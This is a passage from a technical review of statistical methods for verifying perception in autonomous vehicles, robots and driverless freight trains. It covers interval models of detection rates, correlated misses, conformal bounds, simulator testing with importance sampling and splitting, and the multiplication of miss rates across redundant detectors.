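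risk(s) = max over p in [l, u] of [ p × risk(after a detection) + (1 − p) × risk(after a miss) ]

The expression is linear in p, so its maximum is always at l or u. Where several next cells are possible, the calculation uses the one with the highest risk. Taking minima instead gives the lowest risk.

Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses the obstacle in three successive bins, and the intervals for the miss rate in those bins are 0.4 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3. The crash risk then ranges from 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.2%, to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%. Using only the midpoints gives 4%, which doesn't show that the risk could be more than twice as high.

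### Narrow bins or wide ones

Wider bins contain more frames, which reduces the statistical margin, but the detection rate also changes more within each bin. To compare the two effects, suppose engineers have 12,000 independent frames spread evenly over 50 m, want 95% confidence overall, and test a detector that follows the curve above. The table shows the margins in percentage points at about 35 m, where the curve is steepest.

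| Bin width | Frames per bin | Margin for limited data | Widening for change within the bin | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 120 | ±16 | ±1 | ±17 |
| 1 m | 240 | ±11 | ±2 | ±13 |
| 2 m | 480 | ±7 | ±5 | ±12 |
| 5 m | 1,200 | ±4 | ±12 | ±16 |
| 10 m | 2,400 | ±3 | ±24 | ±27 |

Bins of about 2 m are best in this case. With more data, narrower bins would be better, because extra data reduces only the statistical margin. Narrow bins also make the model larger and slower to check.

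In the test with the weighted coin, the car started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The range from the full method contained the true probability of safety at every bin width. Without the widening, the range contained it only for very narrow bins. In this example, 70% of the full widening was enough.

### Comparing the model with simulated crashes

Cleaveland and colleagues then used a real detector, a version of YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m away, which gave 181,000 labelled frames. They also tested the emergency braking system in 500 runs, each starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the probability of a crash.

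They calculated the same probability from the constant-speed frames with four methods:

| Method | Did its range contain the interval from the braking runs? |
|---|---|
| Intervals with widening | At every bin width |
| Intervals without widening | Only with narrow bins |
| Point estimates | Never |
| The logistic curve's own confidence interval | Not with narrow bins |

The point estimates also produced a range, because the motion model does not fully specify the car's movements, but the range never included the measured result. The last method had worked almost perfectly with the weighted coin, whose detection rate followed a logistic curve exactly, but YOLO11's detection rate does not follow one exactly. A confidence interval for a fitted curve covers only uncertainty about the curve's parameters and assumes that its shape is right.

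The success at every bin width is limited evidence that the ranges are useful, since a range from 0 to 1 would contain any result. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their ranges for wide bins as quite conservative and leave narrower ranges to future work. The test also used a brake that fails in two thirds of runs. For a brake allowed to fail once in 1,000 approaches, the upper end of the range would have to be below 0.001, and an extra margin of a few percentage points in each bin could make that impossible.

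The comparison does test whether detection rates from one kind of driving apply to another. The frames came from a car moving at a steady 6 m/s, and the crashes from a car braking from 20 m/s. On a real road, motion blur and the dip of the car's nose under braking could change the detection rate at a given distance. The testers would then have to also bin the frames by speed and braking, which would leave fewer frames in each bin.

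### When the fitted curve is wrong

The guarantee is a theorem with one important assumption, that in every bin the fitted curve changes at least as much as the true detection rate. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the assumption largely held in their tests and leave theoretical investigation of it to later work.

The assumption can fail because a logistic curve in one variable only rises or only falls. A detector might find 90% of obstacles in a bin from 20 to 25 m, except between 22 and 24 m, where the obstacle lines up with a shadow in the background and the rate drops to 30%. The average for the bin is then 66%. If the fitted curve changes by 10 percentage points across the bin and the statistical margin is 3 points, the interval runs from 53% to 79%. That range is too high for the 2 m where the detector is weakest and too low for the rest of the bin. The error comes from the shape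 of the curve, so more frames would not reduce it. Narrower bins would help, since a bin from 22 to 24 m would show the low rate directly.

### How much 181,000 frames are worth

The Clopper-Pearson intervals also assume that the frames are independent. The 181,000 frames came from 500 runs, or 362 frames per run at about ten frames per second. At 6 m/s, the car moves only 60 cm between frames, so successive images are almost the same.

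A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information is lost. Let n be the total number of frames, m the number per run, and ρ the correlation between the results of two frames from the same run, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that all frames in a run give the same result. Correlation multiplies the variance of the measured rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the frames carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

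effective sample size = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

With ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 181,000 / 37.1, or about 4,900 frames. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces it to about 39,000. With full correlation, it is only 500, one for each run.

Correlation reduces the effective sample size less within a single bin. A 5 m bin contains about 4,300 frames, or eight or nine from each run. With ρ = 0.1 these are equivalent to about 2,450 independent frames, and with full correlation to 500, one per run. Full correlation is more plausible here, because all of a run's frames in the bin fall within less than a second. For a detection rate near 50% and a confidence level of 99.88%, the statistical margin would then be about ±7 percentage points, instead of the ±2.5 points for 4,300 independent frames.

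Testers can estimate ρ by comparing the share of missed frames across runs. Suppose a detector misses 10% of frames overall. If the frames were independent, the share of misses in a run of 362 frames would have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 5 points, the variance is ten times what it would be with independent frames. Setting 1 + 361ρ equal to 10 gives a correlation of 0.025.

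### Ten misses in a row

Correlation also affects the risk on the road. At ten frames per second, a car at 20 m/s covers 2 m between frames. If it needs 25 m to stop and must stay 5 m from the obstacle, it has to start braking by 30 m. It therefore has about ten frames to find an obstacle that comes into range at 50 m. Suppose that one detection is enough to start the brake and keep it on, and that the detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is

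0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

If a detector that misses the obstacle once keeps missing it, the chance of ten misses in a row is 10%, a billion times as high as it would be if the frames were independent. Most detectors will fall between these extremes. In a simple model of such a detector, the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a miss. The overall miss rate stays at 10%, but a miss is more likely after another miss. If r is the probability of a miss after a miss, the chance of ten in a row is 0.1 × r⁹.

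| Probability of a miss after a miss | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,100 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 26 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

All four detectors have the same confusion matrix, so a test that reports only the miss rate per frame cannot distinguish between them. (The same multiplication is a problem for separate detectors on one train, as the freight case explains.)

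Even a small correlation between frames can greatly increase the chance of missing an obstacle in every frame. Suppose some obstacles are harder to see than others, so that each encounter has its own miss rate, and misses within an encounter are independent given that rate. If the rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 10%, and the correlation within an encounter is 0.1, the chance of missing all ten frames is 1.7×10⁻⁵, about 170,000 times the figure for independent frames. Nearly all of this risk comes from a few obstacles with very high miss rates.

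The theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues does not cover dependence between frames. Its proof assumes that the chance of a detection depends only on the car's current state, so ten earlier misses have no effect on the eleventh frame. The intervals provide some protection, since the worst case may use the lowest detection rate in every bin throughout a run. Glare that lasts for a whole approach is covered if the detection rate in glare lies within the interval for each bin. But more test data narrows the intervals, which weakens this protection.

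### Counting encounters or adding a memory

The simplest remedy is to count whole encounters, as in the pedestrian test. If the testers draw the conditions of each approach independently, the samples are independent even if the frames within an approach are closely related. But the sample is much smaller. If the detector found the obstacle in time in all 500 runs, the zero-miss rule would put the miss rate at no more than 0.6% per encounter at 95% confidence. Applied to 181,000 frames without a miss, the same rule gives 0.0017% per frame, but only if the frames are independent. The per-encounter result also applies only to the way the car was driven in the test, because a car at 6 m/s gets more than three times as many frames over the same distance as one at 20 m/s.

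Testers who need detection rates for each distance can still get valid intervals by picking one frame at random from each run in each bin and discarding the others, which leaves 500 independent frames per bin and the margin of ±7 points. Block resampling wastes less data. The testers draw 500 runs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keep all the frames of each run together. They calculate the detection rate in each bin, repeat this thousands of times, and use the spread of the results as the interval. This works for any pattern of correlation within runs, but the confidence level is only approximate. It also fails when misses are very rare. If none of the 500 runs contains a miss in some bin, neither does any resample, and the interval has zero width.

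Even with valid intervals, a memoryless model would still multiply the miss rates to get the probability of ten misses in a row, so the model itself needs a memory. Engineers can double its states so that each one also records whether the detector missed the obstacle in the previous frame, and then measure separate miss rates in every bin for frames that follow a detection and frames that follow a miss. This handles misses that persist for a while and then end. For an obstacle that the detector never recognises, the model needs a hidden type, such as "easy" or "hard", that is drawn at the start of a run and stays fixed until the end. Badithela and colleagues plan to add tracking, which would help with short gaps but not with an obstacle that has never been detected.

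Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, allow for persistent misses without modelling them in detail. Their robot uses a vision-language model, a network that can describe images in words, to recognise hazards such as the area around a wet-floor sign. They point out that a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. They set aside a share γ of the total permitted risk δ for surroundings in which detection may fail completely. For all other surroundings, they assume a detection probability lower than the measured one.

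The rest of the bound concerns r, the distance to the nearest undetected hazard. The quantity

D = c / (r + ℓ)

with positive constants c and ℓ, grows as the robot approaches the hazard and equals c/ℓ when the robot reaches it. The robot moves slowly enough, given how often it gets a new observation, to keep the expected value of D at or below (δ − γ) × c/ℓ. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that D ever reaches c/ℓ to δ − γ, however long the robot drives. Adding γ for the difficult surroundings gives a total risk of at most δ.

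In the worked calculation, the network recognised 85% of unsafe regions in 100 test images, and Ravichandran and colleagues used a statistical lower bound of 75%. At 0.35 m/s and about three seconds per observation, the robot gets three observations over 4 m. They obtained a guarantee that 90% of journeys are safe. They describe giving a third of the permitted risk to γ, but here they set γ to zero, which they admit is not conservative. If the network always failed in a quarter of surroundings and worked perfectly in the rest, only 75% of journeys would be safe. The reduction from 85% to 75% does not cover this case, because it accounts only for the limited number of test images.

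In simulation, the robot behaved correctly in 28 of 30 trials designed to lead it into danger. Even if the trials were independent, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 78% to 99%, so the trials cannot confirm the 90%. They were also five repetitions each of six tasks, so the results may again be correlated.

### Bounding the size of the error

Conformal prediction avoids the problem of correlated frames by giving each run a single score. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use it to bound how large perception errors are, instead of how often they occur. The score is the largest error in the run. After n test runs, the testers sort the scores, and the bound is the k-th smallest, where

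k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the test runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is no higher than the 95th score is at least 95%. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the method only compares whole runs.

A single bound would be too large for most situations, since the largest error usually occurs where the camera's view is worst. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the system's states into regions and calculate a bound for each from the largest error in each run there. They divide α among the regions, so by Boole's inequality all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. They choose the borders between regions with a search algorithm, using separate runs from those that set the bounds.

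A reachability analysis then uses the bounds to calculate every state the system can reach while the perception error stays within them. If none of these states is unsafe, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The analysis assigns no probabilities to individual errors, so it does not need to multiply probabilities across frames.

Geng and colleagues tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from deliberately blurred images. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions and a target of 95%, the errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of the test runs. The sets of reachable positions were 21% smaller in total than with the best earlier method, which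 sets a separate bound for each time step. However, the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48, because a set that overlaps several regions splits into separate branches. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with the earlier method.

The conformal method needs a weaker assumption about frames than the interval MDP does, but stricter conditions for the runs. Its test runs must use the same controller as the final system, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues could analyse a braking car using frames from constant-speed driving. The 95% is also an average over possible sets of test runs, so a particular set may give bounds that hold for 94% or 96% of future runs. The figure therefore combines the required probability and the confidence level, which were separate in the pedestrian test.

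The remaining 5% of runs have no guarantee. Lowering that share requires many more runs. For a total risk of 0.001 divided equally among seven regions, at least 6,999 runs must pass through each region. With fewer, k is larger than the number of scores and there is no finite bound.

The network in Mountain Car estimates a position from every image, but an object detector that misses an obstacle gives no position, so the error has no size. If testers count a miss as an infinite error and more than 5% of runs contain one, the 95% bound will usually be infinite. They could instead score each approach by the longest time that the detector goes without reporting the obstacle. If the 95th smallest score in 99 approaches is 0.4 seconds, there is a 95% chance that the longest gap in a new approach will be at most 0.4 seconds, even if misses come in clusters. At 20 m/s, the car would then need to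 allow an extra 8 m for braking.

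## Driving simulators: statistical model checking of whole runs and of rare crashes

The braking analyses needed a model of how perception errors in successive frames are related. A driving simulator can be used without such a model, because the vehicle's own software runs in a simulated world and each complete drive counts as one sample, regardless of how the misses within it are related.

In 2018, Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues applied statistical model checking to two systems from the research institute Inria and the carmaker Renault (*Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving*). One perceives the surroundings with lidar, a laser scanner, and the other decides how a car should accelerate or brake at a junction.

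### Simulator, monitor and statistical test

Three programs work in a loop. The simulator draws random starting conditions, such as the type, position and speed of the other vehicle, and produces a trace of the run. A monitor checks the trace against a temporal-logic formula. The statistical program adds the verdict to its count and either requests another run or stops, depending on the accuracy the testers set.

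Quilbeuf and colleagues set the accuracy with the same kind of bound as in the pedestrian test, but do not state their margin or number of runs. With this bound, a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence would take 738 runs.

They call their formulas key performance indicators, and every temporal operator in them has a time limit. For comfort, the acceleration must stay below a bound b throughout the crossing, which lasts t seconds:

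G≤t ( acceleration ≤ b )

A relaxed version lets the car exceed the bound, but never for more than a second:

G≤t F≤1 ( acceleration ≤ b )

In every simulated crossing, the decision system kept its acceleration and braking below 2 m/s², but no run stayed below 0.8 m/s² throughout. The system avoided stopping in the middle of the junction in about 90% of runs. The other 10% need a closer look, because the formula does not distinguish a justified emergency stop from a car blocking the junction by mistake. How strongly the runs support the 2 m/s² limit also depends on how many there were. If there were 738, the true rate of exceeding it could still be 0.4%.

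The perception system, CMCDOT, produces an occupancy grid. It divides the surroundings into cells and estimates how likely each cell is to contain something fixed or moving. It also estimates the risk of a collision one, two and three seconds ahead. The requirement for each of these times is

G≤t ( (collision ⇒ 1 − risk < τ) ∧ (¬collision ⇒ risk < τ) )

With τ = 0.2, the estimated risk must be above 0.8 whenever a collision lies ahead and below 0.2 whenever none does. The simulator computes whether a collision lies ahead from the true positions, assuming that all vehicles keep their current speed. The formula is very strict because the estimate must jump from below 0.2 to above 0.8 in a single time step when a collision first comes within two seconds. A system that reacts a tenth of a second late fails the whole run. A short grace period, as in the relaxed comfort formula, would fix this.

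Quilbeuf and colleagues give no results for CMCDOT. They found it hard to define what makes a grid good, since each available measure covers only one aspect. A 2019 follow-up, *Validation of Perception and Decision-Making Systems for Autonomous Driving*, describes both systems but again presents validation results for the decision system. The method is therefore better tested on driving decisions than on perception.

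### Splitting a drive into segments

A long drive passes through many conditions, and testing every route from start to finish repeats much of the same work. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, which supplied the bright and dark tables for the taxiing network TaxiNet, divides a run into segments with one condition each. It calculates probabilities from Markov chains instead of sampling them. For two segments of 20 steps, starting centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, the worst-case chance of breaking the position or heading limit is:

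| Light in the two segments | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model in effect draws the light afresh at every step, which makes its result ten times too high for a bright day.

To join segments, the method stores two things for each: a list b of the failure probabilities from every starting state, and a matrix A of the probabilities of ending in each state without having failed. The failure probabilities for two segments in a row are then

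b = b₁ + A₁ b₂

because the aircraft either fails in the first segment or survives it and fails in the next, starting from wherever it ended up. Calculating the stored values for TaxiNet took 80 seconds, after which any sequence needs only a few multiplications. PRISM needed 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright segments.

When nobody knows the order of the segments in advance, a simpler rule gives an upper bound for k of them:

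P( failure ) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k

The rule applies only if each segment fails with probability at most ε from every permitted distribution of starting states, and an aircraft that has not failed finishes the segment in a distribution that is also permitted. This condition matters because the starting position has a large effect. If the aircraft probably starts at the far right of the taxiway, the 3.0% for two bright segments rises to 21.5%.

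For bright segments, an automatic solver confirmed a suitable condition with ε = 1%. The probability of a failure is then at most 9.6% over ten segments and at most 63% over a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark segments, ε is 30.6%, so the bound reaches 97% after ten segments.

The bound can also be loose. In a model of a small race car with lidar, the chance of failing somewhere in four right turns is 6.9% from a good start. The rule for any mixture of right turns and straights has an ε of 13% per segment, which gives a bound of 43% for four segments.

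Engineers can use the same rule with sampled segments, but this can take many more simulations. Suppose a drive consists of 100 segments of four types and may fail at most once in 1,000 drives. Each segment may then fail with probability at most 10⁻⁵. For 95% confidence in all four bounds together, each type needs about 438,000 runs without a failure, or 1.75 million in total. Testing one complete route takes about 3,000 drives without a failure, which contain 300,000 segments. Splitting a single route into segments therefore requires almost six times as much simulation. It is worthwhile when engineers can reuse the segment results for six or more routes, or for routes that nobody has planned yet.

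### Reusing sampled segments

*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) combines sampled estimates in this way. Its segments are a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout.

Two kinds of information have to pass from one segment to the next. One is the progress of the formula. A requirement that permits only one near-stop per drive depends on whether the car has already used it up, so the method evaluates each recorded run from every possible state of the monitor. The other is the physical state of the car. Test runs of the intersection begin at speeds and positions that the testers chose, but cars arriving from a straight road have a different mix. The method corrects this with a weight for each run:

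weight = density of its starting state among arriving cars / density of that state among test starts

If cars arrive at about 15 m/s three times as often as test runs start at that speed, each of those runs counts three times. If no test run starts near 15 m/s, weighting can't make up for the missing data, so the distribution of starting speeds in the tests must overlap with the distribution of arrival speeds. The method also assumes that the driving software reacts only to the current state. If the software tracks objects over time, that state must include its memory.

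Pomalapally and colleagues compared the method with whole-route sampling in the simulator MetaDrive, using seven routes and four formulas. Whole-route sampling took 1,000 runs per route, for a total of 7,000 runs and about 23,000 segments. The new method took 1,000 runs of each segment type, for a total of 4,000 segments. For most of the 28 pairs of route and formula, the two estimates differed by only a few percentage points. The largest difference was 11.6 points (42.6% instead of 31.0%), which the researchers attribute to poor matching of states where segments join.

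On routes with a fixed order, the new method made the car look safer than it was, which is a concern. It gave a higher probability of meeting the two safety formulas in nine of ten cases, by up to 7.8 points, and random variation in 1,000 runs does not explain the larger gaps.

With 15 minutes of simulation per method, the segment method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as simulating whole routes. Its estimates came within 2.9 points of its own 1,000-run results, compared with 3.9 points for whole routes. When both methods had the same total computing time, the gap was 3.8 points for segments and 3.9 for whole routes, so the advantage comes from running segments in parallel and reusing them.

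### Crashes too rare to count

Many of those requirements failed in a third of runs or more. A crash may happen once in a million. Let p be the probability of a crash and r the relative error of the estimate, meaning its standard deviation divided by p. Plain sampling then needs about

n = 1 / (p × r²)

runs, a rule that O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, use as their starting point. For p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10%, that is 100 million runs. A commercial truck simulator used by Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, took 26 hours for 2,000 runs. At that speed, 100 million would take 150 years on one machine. Testers who want only a pass or fail verdict can use the 3/p rule or a sequential test, but even 3 million runs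 without a crash would take four and a half years.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each run counts with a weight, which is its probability P in normal traffic divided by its probability Q in the altered traffic:

estimate of p = (1/n) × sum of P(run) / Q(run) over the runs that crash

For example, suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one run out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cases. The crash probability is 10⁻⁶. The testers now make the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs. Such a run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs they can expect 5,000 hard stops and 50 crashes, which gives

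50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

The relative error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need 50 million runs for the same precision, so the method is 5,000 times as fast here.

The best choice of Q would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have the weight p, so a single run would give the exact answer. But nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing p. The cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds. Each round simulates some runs, picks out the most dangerous (say, 1%) and shifts the distribution towards them.

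O'Kelly and colleagues used this method to test a car driving among five others on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained a network on recorded traffic to imitate human drivers, then varied the network's settings and the cars' initial positions and speeds. The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as normal traffic. It boxed the tested car in, and the cars behind drove 20% faster.

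The gain depended on how rare the event was. For a time to collision below 0.14 seconds (probability roughly 10⁻⁵), 100,000 weighted runs gave a standard error about 40% smaller than 100,000 plain runs. For an event with a probability near 0.2%, there was no gain. The first search for a good distribution took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, five times as many runs as the final estimate. Those extra runs are easier to justify if testers can reuse the distribution. For a second driving system, which used camera images, 20 rounds of 1,000 runs were enough.

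Weights become a problem in long runs because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. If 300 steps each contribute a factor of 0.9, their product is 2×10⁻¹⁴. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided this by having all surrounding vehicles drive as recorded drivers do, except that one vehicle occasionally makes a hostile move at a critical moment. At every other step the factor is 1. A network learns when to make such moves, and its training uses only the critical moments, which made up about 0.2% of the steps on a two-lane highway.

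On that highway, the tested car crashed in 1.58×10⁻⁷ of plain 400 m runs and in 0.3% of the altered ones. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million plain runs or 91,000 weighted ones, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. For simulated trips of 25 km, the factor was 940. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, where plain testing would have taken more than 20 million on either track. These factors don't account for training the network, though the same network worked for a second simulated car without retraining.

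### Reaching a rare crash in stages

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, does not need an altered distribution. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For a collision with the car ahead, the testers could use the smallest gap during the run:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs and find the gap that the closest 10% got below.
2. Use those 100 runs as starting points for 1,000 new ones, all of which must also get below that gap. The testers can continue each run from the moment it reached the level, or slightly change its initial conditions and keep the changes that still reach it.
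3. Find the gap that the closest 10% of the new runs got below, and repeat until the gap is zero.

If six levels each have a probability of 0.1, the crash probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. With independent runs, the squared relative errors of the levels add up, and each is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009:

r = √( 6 × 0.009 ) = 0.23

So 6,000 runs give a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.054), or about 18.5 million.

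In practice, estimates are less precise than the ideal formula predicts, because runs that start from the same ancestor resemble each other. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of rare failures in AI systems, allots 20,000 samples to each of five levels to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵, while the ideal formula gives only 4,500 per level. The total of 100,000 is still a hundredth of the ten million samples that plain sampling would need for a 10% error.

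Industry practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing driving systems, said that they already use subset simulation in their tests, but that the large number of variables in a traffic scenario limits it.

### Failures that the search never reaches

Both methods can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. In the hard-braking example, suppose that the detector also misses pedestrians in a certain kind of shadow, and that this causes a crash in one out of 100,000 runs without hard braking. The true crash probability is then 1.1×10⁻⁵. The altered traffic includes only 5,000 runs without hard braking, and there is a 95% chance that none of them contains such a crash. In that case, the testers report 10⁻⁶ with an error of 14%, although the true probability is eleven times higher. If one shadow crash does occur, its weight of 2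 raises the estimate to about 2×10⁻⁴, which is 18 times too high.

The estimate is still unbiased, because these errors cancel out over many repetitions. According to Feng and colleagues, this requires that every run that can end in a crash remain possible in the altered traffic. The example meets this condition, but that does not help testers who carry out the procedure only once. By the 3/p rule, their 5,000 ordinary runs without a crash show only that such crashes happen in fewer than 0.06% of runs.

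A guarantee for a finite number of weighted runs has to allow for this. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives one from concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. In the example, where the largest weight is 2, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.027 at 95% confidence. This margin covers the hidden crashes but is far too wide to support a claim of 10⁻⁶.

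In multilevel splitting, the measure of danger can cause the same error. If the levels depend on the gap to the car ahead, the first selection keeps runs with small gaps, and all later runs are variations on them. The shadow crash has a 1% chance of appearing among the first 1,000 runs and little chance afterwards. Measuring the distance to any object may not help, because a detector that misses a pedestrian completely can turn a safe run into a crash without a series of near misses. For perception, the time until the first detection or the detector's confidence score might be a better measure.

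Wang and colleagues replace the hand-made measure with a learned one, which scores how close a sample is to known failures. This needs labelled examples of failures, so it may not find kinds of failure missing from those examples. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) instead uses a mixture of several altered distributions, which can cover separate failure regions. It gave accurate results in numerical examples for probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, but its search can also miss failure regions.

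Training can make the problem worse. When Feng and colleagues trained their network on traffic it had generated itself, crashes became more frequent during training, yet the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging policy.

The truck study by Warner and colleagues shows how little the number of crashes can reveal. A vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the simulator adds random errors to the position that the truck perceives. The planner is a commercial product from Torc Robotics. It had no collision in 2,000 plain runs, while a simple standard driver model crashed in 40% of them. The researchers then searched for failures with two learning methods:

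| Method | Collisions | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 94.6% of 300 runs | Mostly variants of one pattern, with unlikely errors |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 9 of 300 runs | More varied collisions, with likelier errors |

The study does not weight the runs, so neither percentage is a crash rate. The method with more collisions explored less, and the nine collisions from the other method were more informative. In five of those nine, the truck could still have braked in time, so the planner was at fault. The study's best evidence about the crash rate is the 2,000 plain runs, which support an upper limit of 0.15% for this one manoeuvre.

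### From the simulator to the road

All these methods estimate how often the vehicle fails with simulated sensors in simulated traffic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real outcomes. Gerwinn, Möhlmann and Sieper (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Scenario-based verification of ADAS*, argue that an overall safety assessment needs simulation results that relate to real scenes.

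Errors in the frequency of events are the easiest to correct. If road data show that drivers brake hard in one run in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, the weight in the example rises from 0.0002 to 0.002, and the same 50 crashes give an estimate of 10⁻⁵ without any new simulation. It is harder to correct errors in how the simulated drivers behave. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their traffic model on recordings of people driving among other people, which do not show how people react to an automated car. They acknowledge that the crash probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is right, though a search with a wrong model can still find dangerous situations worth fixing.

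Reweighting cannot correct a sensor model in which the simulated camera detects objects that a real camera would miss. Quilbeuf and colleagues list what their lidar simulation needs, including the shape and reflectivity of each vehicle and the effect of heavy rain or snow. They could add Gaussian noise to the sensor, and they planned to compare the results with tests on a proving ground.

Warner and colleagues treat their simulated sensor noise as a requirement, so they do not need to measure a real sensor. At 50 m, for example, the standard deviation of the position error along the road is 2 m. They argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. This is plausible for errors of the same kind, but a smaller error that lasts for several seconds could be more dangerous than a larger one that changes at every step. The noise never makes a vehicle disappear, so the test leaves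 out misdetections. Warner and colleagues did not examine the gap between simulation and reality.

One way to examine it is to repeat real drives in the simulator with the same road, traffic and weather. For each pair of runs,

P( failure on the road ) ≤ P( failure in simulation ) + P( failure on the road but not in simulation )

Suppose the first term on the right is 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 representative pairs contain no case of the second kind. At 95% confidence, the second term can still be as high as 0.3%, and so can the failure rate on the road. Lowering this bound to 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million real drives without such a case, as many as road testing would need without a simulator.

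Testers therefore have to compare more common events, using measures such as the detection rate at each distance, the delay before braking and the frequency of near misses. The earlier braking tests in CARLA compared simulated runs only with other simulated runs. With 500 independent real approaches, testers can measure a detection rate of 90% at 40 m to within about 2.6 percentage points, so they could tell that a simulated rate of 95% was wrong. But 500 approaches are too few to check for glare that occurs once in 100,000 approaches and blinds the real camera but not the simulated one. For that, testers need recordings of the glare, or a physical model of the lens and image sensor that they have tested under strong light.

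## Driverless freight trains: multiplying the miss rates of redundant detectors

Engineers who cannot test for a failure rate of one in a million can try to calculate it from higher rates they can test. If two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use this multiplication to argue that cameras alone could make a slow driverless freight train safe enough.

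Driverless metros have run for decades on tracks closed off from the public, but a freight train on the open network can meet a person, a fallen tree or a car stuck on a level crossing. The hazard is that the detection system reports "no obstacle" when there is one. The target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ such hazards per hour, which Gleirscher and colleagues justify because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night at exactly this rate would have about nine hazards in ten years.

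### Six channels that must all miss

The train has three detection modules, each with two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. An obstacle therefore goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

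Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published results that neither kind of channel could yet miss fewer than 2% of obstacles. Their worked example uses 4%, and assumes that the system meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day:

one module: 0.04² = 0.0016
three modules: 0.0016³ = 4.1×10⁻⁹
hazards per hour: (2/24) × 4.1×10⁻⁹ = 3.4×10⁻¹⁰

The result is about 300 times better than the target. One module alone would have a hazard rate of 0.0016/12, or 1.3×10⁻⁴ per hour. The paper gives 6×10⁻⁵, which is close to the value for one demand a day, but this slip does not affect the final figure. Two modules would narrowly miss the target, at 2.1×10⁻⁷ per hour.

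If the misses are independent, six channels that each miss one obstacle in ten would still meet the target, at 8.3×10⁻⁸ per hour. Whether the true miss rate is 4% or 5% therefore hardly matters, and the argument depends almost entirely on independence.

### The continuous-time model

Gleirscher and colleagues did not simply assume that a module's failure rate is the product of its channels' miss rates. They modelled a module as a continuous-time Markov chain that includes faulty sensors, broken communication and errors in the voter, which is the logic that combines the channels' answers. Each processing step has a rate λ, and a possible fault splits it into two competing transitions. For a channel that is looking at an obstacle, these are

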